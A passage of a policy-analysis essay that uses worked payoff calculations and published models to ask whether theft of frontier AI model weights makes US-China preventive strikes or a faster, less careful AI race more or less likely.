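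In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions. Theft could add to that uncertainty, because the leader would know that its rival had a copy of the weights but not what it had done with them. If Kreps is right, parity is safer when both sides can see it than when one has reached it in secret.

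Parity can also make rivals less likely to attack, provided neither gains much by striking first. If a state in the example lost 1.1 units by being struck, instead of 4, it would do better to wait unless it thought an attack was about 90% likely. Mazarr attributes the nuclear peace of the Cold War to this condition, since each side could still retaliate after the other's worst possible attack. He wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI facilities so that nobody could expect to gain by striking them first.

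A small lead can also quickly become a large one once AI systems improve themselves. By September 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in its methods every week, so a two-month lead equals more than eight years of ordinary progress. Theft is therefore most likely to discourage an attack while progress is gradual, when the rivals have the least reason to attack anyway.

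Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so that no single moment gives one state the chance to dominate. That would weaken both the leader's preventive motive and the reciprocal fear. He concedes that a government that believed otherwise might still attack.

### What a strike could achieve

The first difficulty for a leading state whose model has been stolen is that bombing cannot take the weights back. The stolen model in *AI 2027* takes up about three terabytes, which fits on one or two hard drives, and a thief could hide spare copies anywhere. A strike can destroy only the chips that run the model and the buildings and power supplies they depend on, so the thief would still have the weights after rebuilding. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could move its training to other sites, spread it over many, or put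 it underground. They were discussing Chinese attacks on American projects, but an American attacker would face the same obstacles.

Supporters of the provocation argument can answer that the leader may only need to delay the thief. If the leader is six months from a decisive advantage, setting the thief back by a year is enough. Chips are also the trailing state's greatest shortage, and export controls would make it hard to replace any destroyed in an attack.

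But a shortage of chips makes a strike less necessary as well as more effective, since a thief that is short of them may fall behind anyway, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027*. A thief with plenty of chips threatens the lead more, but it has more sites to hit and recovers more easily. The leader gains most from striking a thief that has enough chips to catch up and keeps most of them in a few exposed places. In *AI 2027*, more than half of DeepCent's computing power ends up at one site, but China has hardened the site and built it at the world's largest nuclear power station.

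Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That objection would be decisive if the leader had to hit them all, but hitting only the biggest might give it enough time. The leader could also try cyberattacks and sabotage first, though Wildeford and Delaney think cyberattacks alone might not stop a project.

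Mazarr also argues that a state could stop a preventive strike if it reached superintelligence before the strike came. A leading state that is still ahead after a theft therefore has reason to put its effort into reaching superintelligence first, and Aschenbrenner expects it to respond this way.

The leading state must also decide when to strike. Mazarr objects to MAIM partly because gradual progress offers no obvious threshold for an attack, as do Wildeford and Delaney. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that reliably monitoring a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges.

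Theft partly removes this difficulty, since a detected theft is a single event with a date, and a government could announce in advance that it would treat one as grounds for attack. But the leader would still not know how well the thief could run the model or how fast the thief was improving it. If the leader struck too early, it might start a war over a model the thief could barely use, and if it waited for proof, the thief might already have used the model to train a better one.

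### Whether a leader would take the risk

Any strike on Chinese territory would be an attack on a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 nuclear posture review, in which the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, to show how easily a conflict over AI could escalate. China could therefore risk nuclear war by crippling an American AI project with a cyberattack. They think China's leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. A leading state whose weights are stolen usually has less at stake, because the theft threatens it with parity rather than domination. If fear of nuclear war could restrain China, it should restrain the leading state even more.

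The leading state may not expect parity to last. Aschenbrenner imagines China skipping every safety precaution to race through an intelligence explosion, and so coming to dominate the United States. A government that believed this would see the theft as the start of its subjugation. It would then be as frightened as the trailing state in the original dilemma, and it would have better weapons.

The leading state might also believe that its AI would let it strike safely. In the Kreps, Brundage and colleagues collection, Fearon argues that even AI as capable as people could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably, while the attacker can never rehearse the attack under real conditions. Karl Mueller replies in the same volume that stability depends on what decision-makers believe, whether or not they are right. Even so,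 the leading state would have to be very confident in an untested technology before relying on it to survive retaliation. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* predicts the opposite effect, because uncertainty about new weapons and tactics would make open war more of a gamble.

Custom also discourages attacks. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training an AI model as legitimate and launching missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. A state that steals model weights weakens its own claim to that protection, though states constantly spy on one another without going to war over it. Delaney notes that accepted strategic ideas can change quickly. For example, few people in the 1930s would have taken mutual assured destruction seriously.

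### Milder responses

The leader also has ways to respond that carry much less risk of war. In *AI 2027*, the White House sends military and intelligence staff to help protect OpenBrain, wiretaps the company's employees and tightens chip export controls. It also prepares to seize other American companies' data centres for OpenBrain, which would raise the company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. By May, three months after the theft, officials are satisfied that the weights are secure for now.

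That is much faster than Aschenbrenner thought possible. If the scenario is right about the timing, the leading state can prevent the next theft without attacking anyone. If Aschenbrenner is right, the rival could keep stealing models for years, and the leading state's motive to strike would persist for as long as the thefts did.

Cutting off the American chips that Chinese companies buy or rent abroad could achieve some of what bombing would, without an attack on Chinese territory. It would hurt even a thief that ran the stolen model only in China, because its domestic chips would also have to do the computing that the rented ones had done.

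The leader could also try to make the stolen model less useful by hinting that it contains hidden flaws. The thief might then spend months checking the model before using it in any weapons. Delaney suggests that China might similarly plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, to stop the United States from trusting it with sensitive work.

The United States could also adopt a more patient policy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise it to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They do not ask it to win the race or to restrict the race's pace. Under this policy, the United States would prepare for a rival's progress, whether it came from theft or research.

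A leading state that discovers a theft has many alternatives to open attack, and is much more likely to turn to sabotage, sanctions and tighter security. Open attack becomes plausible mainly if the theft comes late in the race, when the leader already has a military advantage and the thief could soon take it away.

Milder responses to a theft can also revive the trailing state's fears and give it a stronger motive to attack than it had before. In *AI 2027*, China's hawks call for action against Taiwan after Washington has tightened its chip controls and caught the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain. By then China has an ageing stolen model, little prospect of copying the next one and fewer ways to buy the chips it needs.

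## When theft removes a motive to strike and when it only moves it: a worked calculation

Theft of model weights can weaken the trailing state's reason to attack while giving the leading state a new one. A simple calculation can weigh these effects against each other. Its numbers are invented, so it can show how the answer depends on each quantity but not how likely a strike is.

### The calculation

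Let D be the loss the trailing state expects if its rival's lead persists, and D′ the loss it still expects after stealing the weights. A strike on the rival's AI project has a probability s of working, and if it works, it removes the loss. Whether or not the strike works, the attacker also expects to suffer harm c from retaliation, escalation and any other consequences.

Before a theft, the trailing state can expect a strike to save it sD, so it strikes if sD is greater than c. After a theft, it fears only D′, so it strikes if sD′ is greater than c.

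The leading state has no reason to strike before the theft, because it expects to stay ahead. How much it loses from the theft is harder to estimate, but the simplest assumption is that one side's loss is the other's gain. The theft improves the trailing state's prospects by D − D′, so on that assumption it worsens the leader's by the same amount, and the leader strikes if s(D − D′) is greater than c.

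Theft therefore prevents a strike only if the trailing state would otherwise have attacked and neither state attacks afterwards:

s × (the larger of D′ and D − D′) < c < sD.

Suppose D = 60, D′ = 20 and s = 0.5. A state's motive is the amount it expects to save by striking. The theft cuts the trailing state's motive from 30 to 10 and raises the leader's from 0 to 20. If a strike costs 25, the trailing state attacks without the theft, and neither state attacks after it. If a strike costs 15, the theft only changes the attacker from the trailing state to the leader, whose motive of 20 now exceeds the cost. At 35, neither state strikes in either case. At 5, both states have reason to strike after the theft, whereas only the trailing state did before.

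The result also depends on how much the stolen copy helps:

| Loss the trailing state still expects (D′) | Trailing state's motive | Leader's motive | Strike costs at which theft prevents an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (the copy is useless) | 30 | 0 | none |
| 45 (the thief is short of chips) | 22.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 to 30 |
| 30 (the copy halves the loss) | 15 | 15 | 15 to 30 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 to 30 |
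| 0 (full parity) | 0 | 30 | none |

The two motives add up to 30 in every row, so under these assumptions theft can divide the motive to strike between the two states but cannot shrink the total. Full parity moves the whole motive to the leader. The larger motive is smallest when the theft halves the trailing state's loss, which leaves each state with a motive of 15. If the attacker would lose less than that by striking, which is half of what the trailing state expects to save by a strike without theft, no amount of theft can prevent one.

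A thief might also overtake its victim, as Aschenbrenner fears China would. If the trailing state expects to end up 20 better off than at parity, D′ is −20 and the leader has lost 80. The leader's motive to strike is then 40, so it would attack even at a cost of 35. At that cost, nobody would have attacked if the weights had stayed safe.

### When the leader has less to lose

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the leader loses exactly what the thief gains. That assumption may well be wrong, since a theft usually threatens the leader only with parity. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, predicts that powerful states would see a rival with sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. But Delaney thinks the United States could satisfy most of its objectives if both countries survived as major powers and neither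 dominated.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, quantify a similar difference. They study whether two powers would keep an agreement to restrain AI, enforced partly by devices built into the chips. They assign a value of 1 to stable parity between the two, 0 to defeat in an AI race, and at most about 1.5 to victory. A state therefore loses 1 by falling from parity to defeat, but at most about 0.5 by falling from dominance to parity.

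If the leader in the example likewise loses half as much as the thief gains, the leader loses 20 when theft cuts D from 60 to 20. Both states then have a motive of 10, so theft prevents an attack at any strike cost between 10 and 30. That range includes 15, where theft previously only changed which state attacked. Even full parity would leave the leader with a motive of 15 instead of 30.

Aarne and Petrie's figures are assumptions, and other assumptions reverse the result. They say that a state which valued territory and resources in simple proportion to their quantity would value victory at between 2 and 10. If victory is worth 2, the stakes are equal again, but if it is worth 3, the leader would lose twice what the thief gains, or 80 in the example, and would have a motive of 40. They also concede that it is unrealistic to treat defeat as no better than nuclear war or destruction by AI,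 since states would probably rather be conquered by humans. If defeat is less bad than their 0 implies, the trailing state has less to lose and the stakes are closer to equal.

The case for tolerating theft is therefore strongest when the leader mainly wants to be safe, and weakest when it wants to dominate. The case also holds only if the leader believes the thief will stop at rough parity.

### When costs and chances differ

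So far both states have had the same chance of a successful strike. If the trailing state's chance were only 0.2, its motive before the theft would be 12, which is below the cost of 15, so it would not attack. The theft would therefore prevent no attack, but afterward the leader, with its chance still at 0.5, would have a motive of 20 and would strike. If instead the trailing state's chance were 0.5 and the leader's 0.2, the theft would reduce the trailing state's motive from 30 to 10, and the leader's would reach only 8. Both are below 15, so the theft would prevent the trailing state's attack without leading the leader to strike.

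It is hard to say which side's strike would be more likely to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues think either could succeed, because nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and a project buried deep enough to be safe could cost several hundred billion dollars. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress at all. A lower chance of success weakens both states' motives to strike. But the leader probably has the harder task, since its strike would leave the stolen copy intact.

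*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual threats of sabotage can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and do enough damage to them. A trailing state that could not do enough damage could not deter the leader from racing. By the reasoning above, theft would also do little to make that state safer, because the leader was not at risk of attack in the first place.

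Costs differ too, and neither state can be sure of the other's. Suppose each state's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, independently of its rival's. Without a theft, the trailing state attacks if its cost is below its motive of 30, so the chance of an attack is 60%. After a theft that leaves D′ at 20, the trailing state strikes with probability 20% and the leader with probability 40%, so the chance that at least one wants to strike is 52%. With D′ at 30 it is 51%, the lowest possible after any theft under these assumptions. The chance falls only slightly because either state might now attack, even though each is less likely to do so than the trailing state was before the theft. If the leader lost only half of what the thief gained, the chance would fall to 36% with D′ at 20.

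States also choose how to strike. A missile attack might work half the time at a cost of 25, and a cyberattack one time in ten at a cost of 3. Before the theft, the trailing state expects a net gain of 5 from missiles (30 − 25) and 3 from a cyberattack (6 − 3), so it fires the missiles. After the theft, neither method is worth its cost to that state. The leader, having lost 40, would also reject missiles, but a cyberattack would save it 4 on average at a cost of 3. The leader now has the motive to strike, but with a cyberattack instead of missiles, which is a considerable gain for peace. The President's retaliation in *AI 2027* follows the same pattern.

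### Hidden theft and mistaken estimates

The leader cannot react to a theft it never discovers. If an attacker would lose 15 by striking and the leader has an even chance of discovering the theft, theft prevents an attack half the time and makes the leader attack instead of its rival the other half. But a leader may also act on suspicion. Its motive is 20 if it is certain of the theft, so it would accept the loss of 15 once it was more than 75% sure, even if its rival had taken nothing.

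Both states may also misjudge the lead, which is harder to measure than a balance of missiles or aircraft. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is difficult to count and assessments of its capabilities are often badly wrong, so two governments may reach different conclusions about the balance of power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* similarly notes that satellite images can show roughly how much computing power a rival has, but not what it is running. Governments also have reason to mislead. The essay cites a story that the Soviet Union flew the same planes over a military parade more than once to make its air force look larger.

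When both states agree on D and D′, their motives cannot add up to more than 30, so at any cost above 15 at most one of them will strike. If they disagree, the total can exceed 30 and both may strike. At a cost of 25, suppose the trailing state believes its stolen copy is nearly obsolete and puts its remaining loss at 52, while the leader believes the thief has almost caught up and also puts its own loss at 52. Each then has a motive of 26 and would attack, although with accurate estimates the theft would have prevented any attack. The leader needs a smaller error to reach this point. Its true motive is 20, so it has to overestimate its loss by just over a quarter, whereas the trailing state's estimate has to be more than two and a half times its true loss.

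Mistakes can also calm both sides. A trailing state that overrates its stolen copy will worry less, and so will a leading state that thinks the thief can hardly use the copy. But overconfidence in one's own AI can make a strike look more likely to succeed, which raises s. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states might go to war because each thinks it has a good chance of winning, and that one of them might not know cyberattacks had already compromised its systems.

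The largest disagreement is about D. One reader of the essay, who had studied the question, put the chance that sole superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage below 10%, while the essay's estimate is above 50%. If living under such an advantage would be a loss of 100 for the trailing state, D is above 50 on the essay's estimate and below 10 on the reader's. A government that agreed with the reader would not strike if it expected to lose more than 5 by striking, so there would be almost no strikes for theft to prevent.

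### Comparison with published models

The closest published model is Patell and Guest's (2026), in an appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint*. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival must decide whether to start a preventive war without knowing if the leader would use the advantage against it. War inflicts a loss of c on each side and always stops the leader. The rival attacks if the chance that the leader is aggressive, multiplied by the loss from subjugation, exceeds c. A 60% chance of losing 100 gives the D of 60 in the example.

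Their model includes no theft, but it suggests another way to reduce D. If the leader could persuade its rival that the chance of aggression was 20%, D would fall to 20, just as it does after the theft. A leader with no wish to dominate would lose nothing by this, so its own motive to strike would stay at zero. The commitment problem arises again here. In the basic version of their model, a promise reassures the rival only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance. They think restraint becomes more feasible when the rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader will get one, or whether the leader would abuse it.

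In Patell and Guest's model, the leader cannot start a war. In one variant, though, an aggressive leader is so afraid of its rival catching up that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, so it declines to reassure the rival. A leader is in a similar position after a theft, when it compares losing its lead with what it would lose by fighting.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing, given the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control of superintelligence. In the outcome labelled "Preemption", both states race and neither attacks. Theft would enter the model as a smaller gap, and it would shift the temptation to race in much the way it shifts the motive to strike. With a winner-takes-all prize, moderate uncertainty and a gap of 0.4 on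 the paper's scale, the formulas imply that the trailing state will pause alongside its rival only if losing control would be at least 2.1 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The leader would pause alongside its rival however small that harm. At parity, both need a ratio of about 0.76. Closing the gap therefore makes the trailing state more willing to pause and the leader less willing.

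Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, likewise uses "preemption" to mean deploying AI first. In Tan's model, a catastrophe caused by the technology harms both states, whoever deploys it, so its size does not affect when each state chooses to deploy. If the second to deploy gets almost nothing, as in the model, a stolen copy that leaves the thief a close second hardly lowers D. Theft would calm the trailing state only if it gave that state a real chance of deploying first, which is the outcome most likely to alarm the leader.

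Katzke and Futerman also leave theft and attack out of their game, in which states can only cooperate or race, although both are central to their written argument. They cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Its players evidently thought attacking was sometimes worthwhile, though they did not have to face the consequences. Researchers disagree widely about whether real governments would think the same. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider preventive war most likely, and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and his colleagues among those who consider it least likely. If the second group is right, c is usually greater than sD, so there is usually no attack for theft to prevent.

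The calculation omits the fear of being attacked first, which Schelling emphasised. Suppose that D′ = 30 and a state loses 20 by striking. Each state has a motive of 15, so neither attacks. Now suppose that being struck first would mean a further loss of 30, which a state could avoid by striking first successfully. If a state is certain that its rival will attack, its motive rises to 30, and it attacks too. It would also attack if it thought the chance of a rival attack was just over one in three. The even split makes the larger motive as small as possible, but fear might still lead each state to attack a rival that it would have left alone if it had trusted that rival to wait.

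## Whether theft speeds or slows the race

Each state's readiness to strike depends partly on how fast the two are racing, and theft could speed up or slow down the race. A state that expects its rival to copy whatever it builds gains less by building it first, so both states may slow down. But each successful theft also helps the rival catch up, and a leader with a close rival may skip safety work to stay ahead.

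### A prize the loser can steal

The argument that theft slows the race has circulated mainly on online forums, where the people who raise it claim only that it is plausible. Easy theft makes winning less valuable and losing less frightening. Better security reverses both effects, giving the state with the secure models more reason to win and its rival more reason to avoid losing.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to set out the usual case for racing, which they then dispute. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. To slow the race, theft would have to change these payoffs enough that racing is no longer always the better choice.

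Suppose that theft transfers an amount t from a state that races alone to its rival, so the racer gets 4 − t and the rival gets t. The payoff from a mutual race can stay at 2, because each state is as likely to be the victim as the thief. If t is above 1, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. A state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, unless t is above 2. Above 2, the thief ends up better off than the state that built the model, so each would rather wait for the other to build it. These thresholds are only illustrative, because only the order of the payoffs matters in the original table. They do suggest that moderate theft would end the race only between states that already had some trust in each other.

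For theft to make losing the race less frightening, the loser must also steal the model before the winner has used its advantage. If the winner could use superintelligence to disable its rival's weapons within a month, a copy stolen in the sixth month would not reduce the benefit of winning.

Companies, not governments, train most of these models, largely to sell them to customers. A company keeps those customers when a foreign intelligence service secretly copies its model. The risk of theft may therefore do little to slow the company, even if it makes the race less attractive to the government.

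China may come closest to illustrating the argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production while accepting models one or two years behind America's. Smuggled chips and stolen technology would keep that gap from growing to four or five years, and China would try to win by putting AI into robots, drones and factories sooner. A government that could not copy anything would have more reason to start a crash programme. However, the article attributes China's patience to its leaders' disbelief in superintelligence, and that disbelief would keep them calm with or without theft.

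Copying has not removed the wish to compete, either. Alibaba is one of the companies that American agencies accuse of distilling American models, yet Roussel and colleagues report that its chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Simulated races also offer the argument little support. Theft of model weights or secret methods was one of the most common events in the games that *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes, yet the paper concludes that good outcomes almost always needed coordination between actors with strong incentives to compete.

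### A rival close behind

The best-known model of the opposite effect is a simple one from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

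A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI. Armstrong and his co-authors call e enmity. It is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by L. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than L below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, winning would therefore pay the second team a little less than s − L, while letting the leader win would pay it s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to compete as long as s is no higher than L/e, so the leader chooses

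s = L/e,

or total safety if L is larger than e.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, for example, the leader sets its safety at 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If a theft halves the lead to 0.2, the leader cuts its safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster triples to 60%. A leader that started with a lead of 1.2 could lose half of it and still choose total safety. At exact parity the formula gives zero safety and certain disaster, so the model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

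The model's most important omission is theft of the winning AI. If the loser could steal it, the loser would gain more from a rival's success, and e would be smaller. If the theft in the example halves e to 0.25 as well as halving the lead, then s = 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, the same as before. Theft makes the leader less careful only if it reduces the lead by a larger proportion than it reduces e. Roussel and colleagues' model also contains both effects. Both states race when they are near parity, but a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

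Past thefts shrink the lead, while e depends on the thefts that both sides still expect, so the order of events matters. The most dangerous sequence is a single theft followed by tight security, because the rival is then close behind and whichever side builds the next model will be the only one to have it. It may also be the most likely, since a theft would persuade a government to pay for better security, as it does in *AI 2027*.

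Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Every team in their model feels the same enmity, every team knows how careful the others are being, and the teams go straight to their final choices instead of adjusting over time. Each team's capability is also fixed, so a leader that has been robbed cannot respond by hiring more researchers or buying more chips. The model also doesn't let it attack.

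Theft could also bring in new competitors. In the model, if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster rises with the number of teams. With maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, it is 50% for two teams and 67% for three. A third state that became a serious contender by stealing a model would therefore add to the danger even if the gap between the United States and China stayed the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result, that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

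In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, the legal and philosophical scholars Goldstein and Salib (2025) dispute the idea that a close rival is a reason to hurry. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with only half a mile left, whose opponent has not yet started, should probably run. Two runners still at the starting line should agree to call the race off. They add that in AI each further step ahead may be worth more than the last, so extra effort helps a state most when it is already winning and least when it is level with its rival. On this view, theft that brought the rivals level would give both a reason to slow down.

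Their conclusion differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues mainly because the competitors in their model can cancel the race, while the teams in the older model can choose only how carefully to run it. Theft would make the rivals equal without giving them a way to agree to cancel. Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to reach parity through a joint laboratory, with enough openness for each to know that the other is not racing in secret. A state that had just caught the other stealing its best model would be less willing to set one up.

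### What each side thinks the other can do

Rivals act on estimates of each other's progress, and a theft changes those estimates. In one online debate, a participant imagined a leader whose model can do 90% of AI research. The leader will need 4 months to build the next generation, but knows only that it will probably take 2 to 8 months. A rival with a fifth of the chips steals the model and will need 20 months to take the same step. The leader knows less about the rival's project than about its own, so it thinks the rival could take 5 to 80 months.

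Without the theft, the rival would first have needed at least a year to build an equal model, and the leader could have counted on about 17 months before the rival took the next step. After the theft, the leader can count on only five months, and it may need eight to take that step itself. The leader is actually 16 months ahead, but it cannot be sure of this, so it has a reason to cut its safety tests short. It also has a year less to negotiate.

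Another participant thought that security would make these fears worse. Suppose two rivals are level, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. Each spends more in case it is behind, then sees the other spending more and raises its own spending again. If each could steal the other's model, both would know they were level and could stop raising their spending, much as nuclear powers are calmer when they can count each other's warheads.

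The comparison with warheads works only up to a point. A country gains no missiles by counting its rival's, but a state that steals a model to inspect it can also use it to build a better one. Extra warheads are of little use once a country has several thousand, whereas a state that left a stolen model idle would worry that its rival was using the original to pull ahead. Theft also informs only the thief, and the victim has to guess what its rival is doing with the copy.

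In theory, better information can make a race safer or more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, it makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. The chance is higher because a team that knows its rival is close also knows it has to take risks to win.

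*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can each choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. The danger grows as the best AI gets further ahead of safety research. If the danger rises steeply, only holding back is stable. If it rises moderately, either holding back or racing can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* attributes what appears to be the same model to Fudenberg and Koh, and reports that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep holding back.

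These results are compatible, because when states are already trying to hold back, knowing a rival's progress makes it easier for them to see whether it is cheating. Without an understanding that both will hold back, each state can use the same knowledge to decide when to cut corners. Spying would therefore be more useful for maintaining a slowdown than for starting one.

### What happened as China came closer

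Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied. This risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

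Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. Players were also more likely to choose it when their opponent had just done so, which raised the odds by more than 80% in the fullest analysis. By this pattern, a theft would make the thief less reckless and the victim more reckless, and each would tend to respond to the other's recklessness by becoming more reckless too.

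The finding is tentative. The researchers had planned to test whether people behave more safely when the maximum risk is 90% instead of 60%, and whether a person's general attitude to risk predicts their choices. They found neither effect, and analyzed the players' positions only afterwards. The calming effect of a lead appeared when both players had just chosen safely, and it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

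Events since January 2025 show how governments and companies react when the gap narrows, although as far as anyone has shown, it narrowed through research and distillation rather than stolen weights. That month DeepSeek released R1, which matched some recent American models, and American leaders immediately spoke of a race. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it made limits on chip sales to China even more important. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, later put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The White House named its AI plan "Winning the Race".

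It is harder to show that R1 changed what these people did. Amodei had argued for stronger export controls a few weeks before he wrote about DeepSeek, so the release gave him a new argument for a policy he already supported. Trump has kept controls on the most advanced chips but has been willing to sell China some powerful ones, such as Nvidia's H200. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that by September 2026 his administration had avoided tougher action against chip smuggling and had not sanctioned the companies it accused of distillation, because it feared that Beijing would respond by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need. A government that put the AI race above everything else would probably have accepted that risk.

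The evidence from spending is also inconclusive. American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, as one would expect in a faster race. But customers want more computing power than the companies can supply, and that could explain the spending even without competition from China. Investors first took R1 as bad news for the chip industry, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

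The clearest link between a lead and safety is in Anthropic's written safety policy. An earlier version committed the company to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Williams and Freund call the rewrite its most significant update yet in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise holds until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

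If a rival stole such a model and Anthropic found out, that condition would immediately fail. Anthropic separately promises to match its competitors' precautions if all of them can show that theirs are strong, but a state that had just stolen a model would be unlikely to show this. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Anthropic's stated reason for the change is that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", and the policy does not show that Chinese progress caused the change. So a leading developer has decided in advance that its caution will depend partly on its lead, much as Armstrong and colleagues predicted, but nobody has yet seen it drop a precaution because a rival came close.

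Anthropic also makes the argument about China directly in *2028* (2026). It warns that a close race would press firms in both countries to release models without proper safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. It wants a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, partly because it expects China to be more willing to discuss safety if it is behind. Anthropic has first-hand knowledge of competitive pressure, but it competes with Chinese firms and would benefit from the controls it recommends.

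### Whether the leader would use its lead for safety

Theft can reduce safety only if the leader would otherwise have used its lead to be careful. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei urged companies to give safety work time to catch up, but wrote that any slowdown would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If American companies had a six-month lead and followed this rule, a theft that cut the lead by three months would also remove three months of possible safety work.

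*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposed slowing down because he did not want to lose the lead, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Tests have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, but many people still describe China as catching up or about to win. If no lead ever feels large enough for the leader to slow down, theft takes away time that the leader would not have used for safety anyway.

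The size of the lead may also matter less if the follower depends on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies, which learn from American models and methods, to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. If American companies delayed each new model's release by six months for testing, Chinese companies would go about six months without new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

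Theft would undo part of this, because a spy could copy a finished model the day training ends, however long the company waited to release it. Any time spent on testing would then shorten the lead by the same amount. A leader that slowed development itself would be in a better position, because a thief cannot copy a model that does not exist yet. The thief could still use its latest copy for its own research, though a shortage of chips would limit that research.

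The claim that theft reduces safety is therefore somewhat better supported than the claim that it slows the race, because a leading developer has stated in writing that a lead and caution are connected. But the strength of the safety claim depends on Washington being willing to slow down, and it has not shown that willingness.

### From a faster race to an attack

A faster race leaves governments less time to find out what their rivals intend. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make cooperation on safety harder and to encourage secrecy. They think officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Officials who would take that risk might also take large risks with military force. If winning the race is worth less, a state has less to fear from a rival's success and so has less reason to attack.

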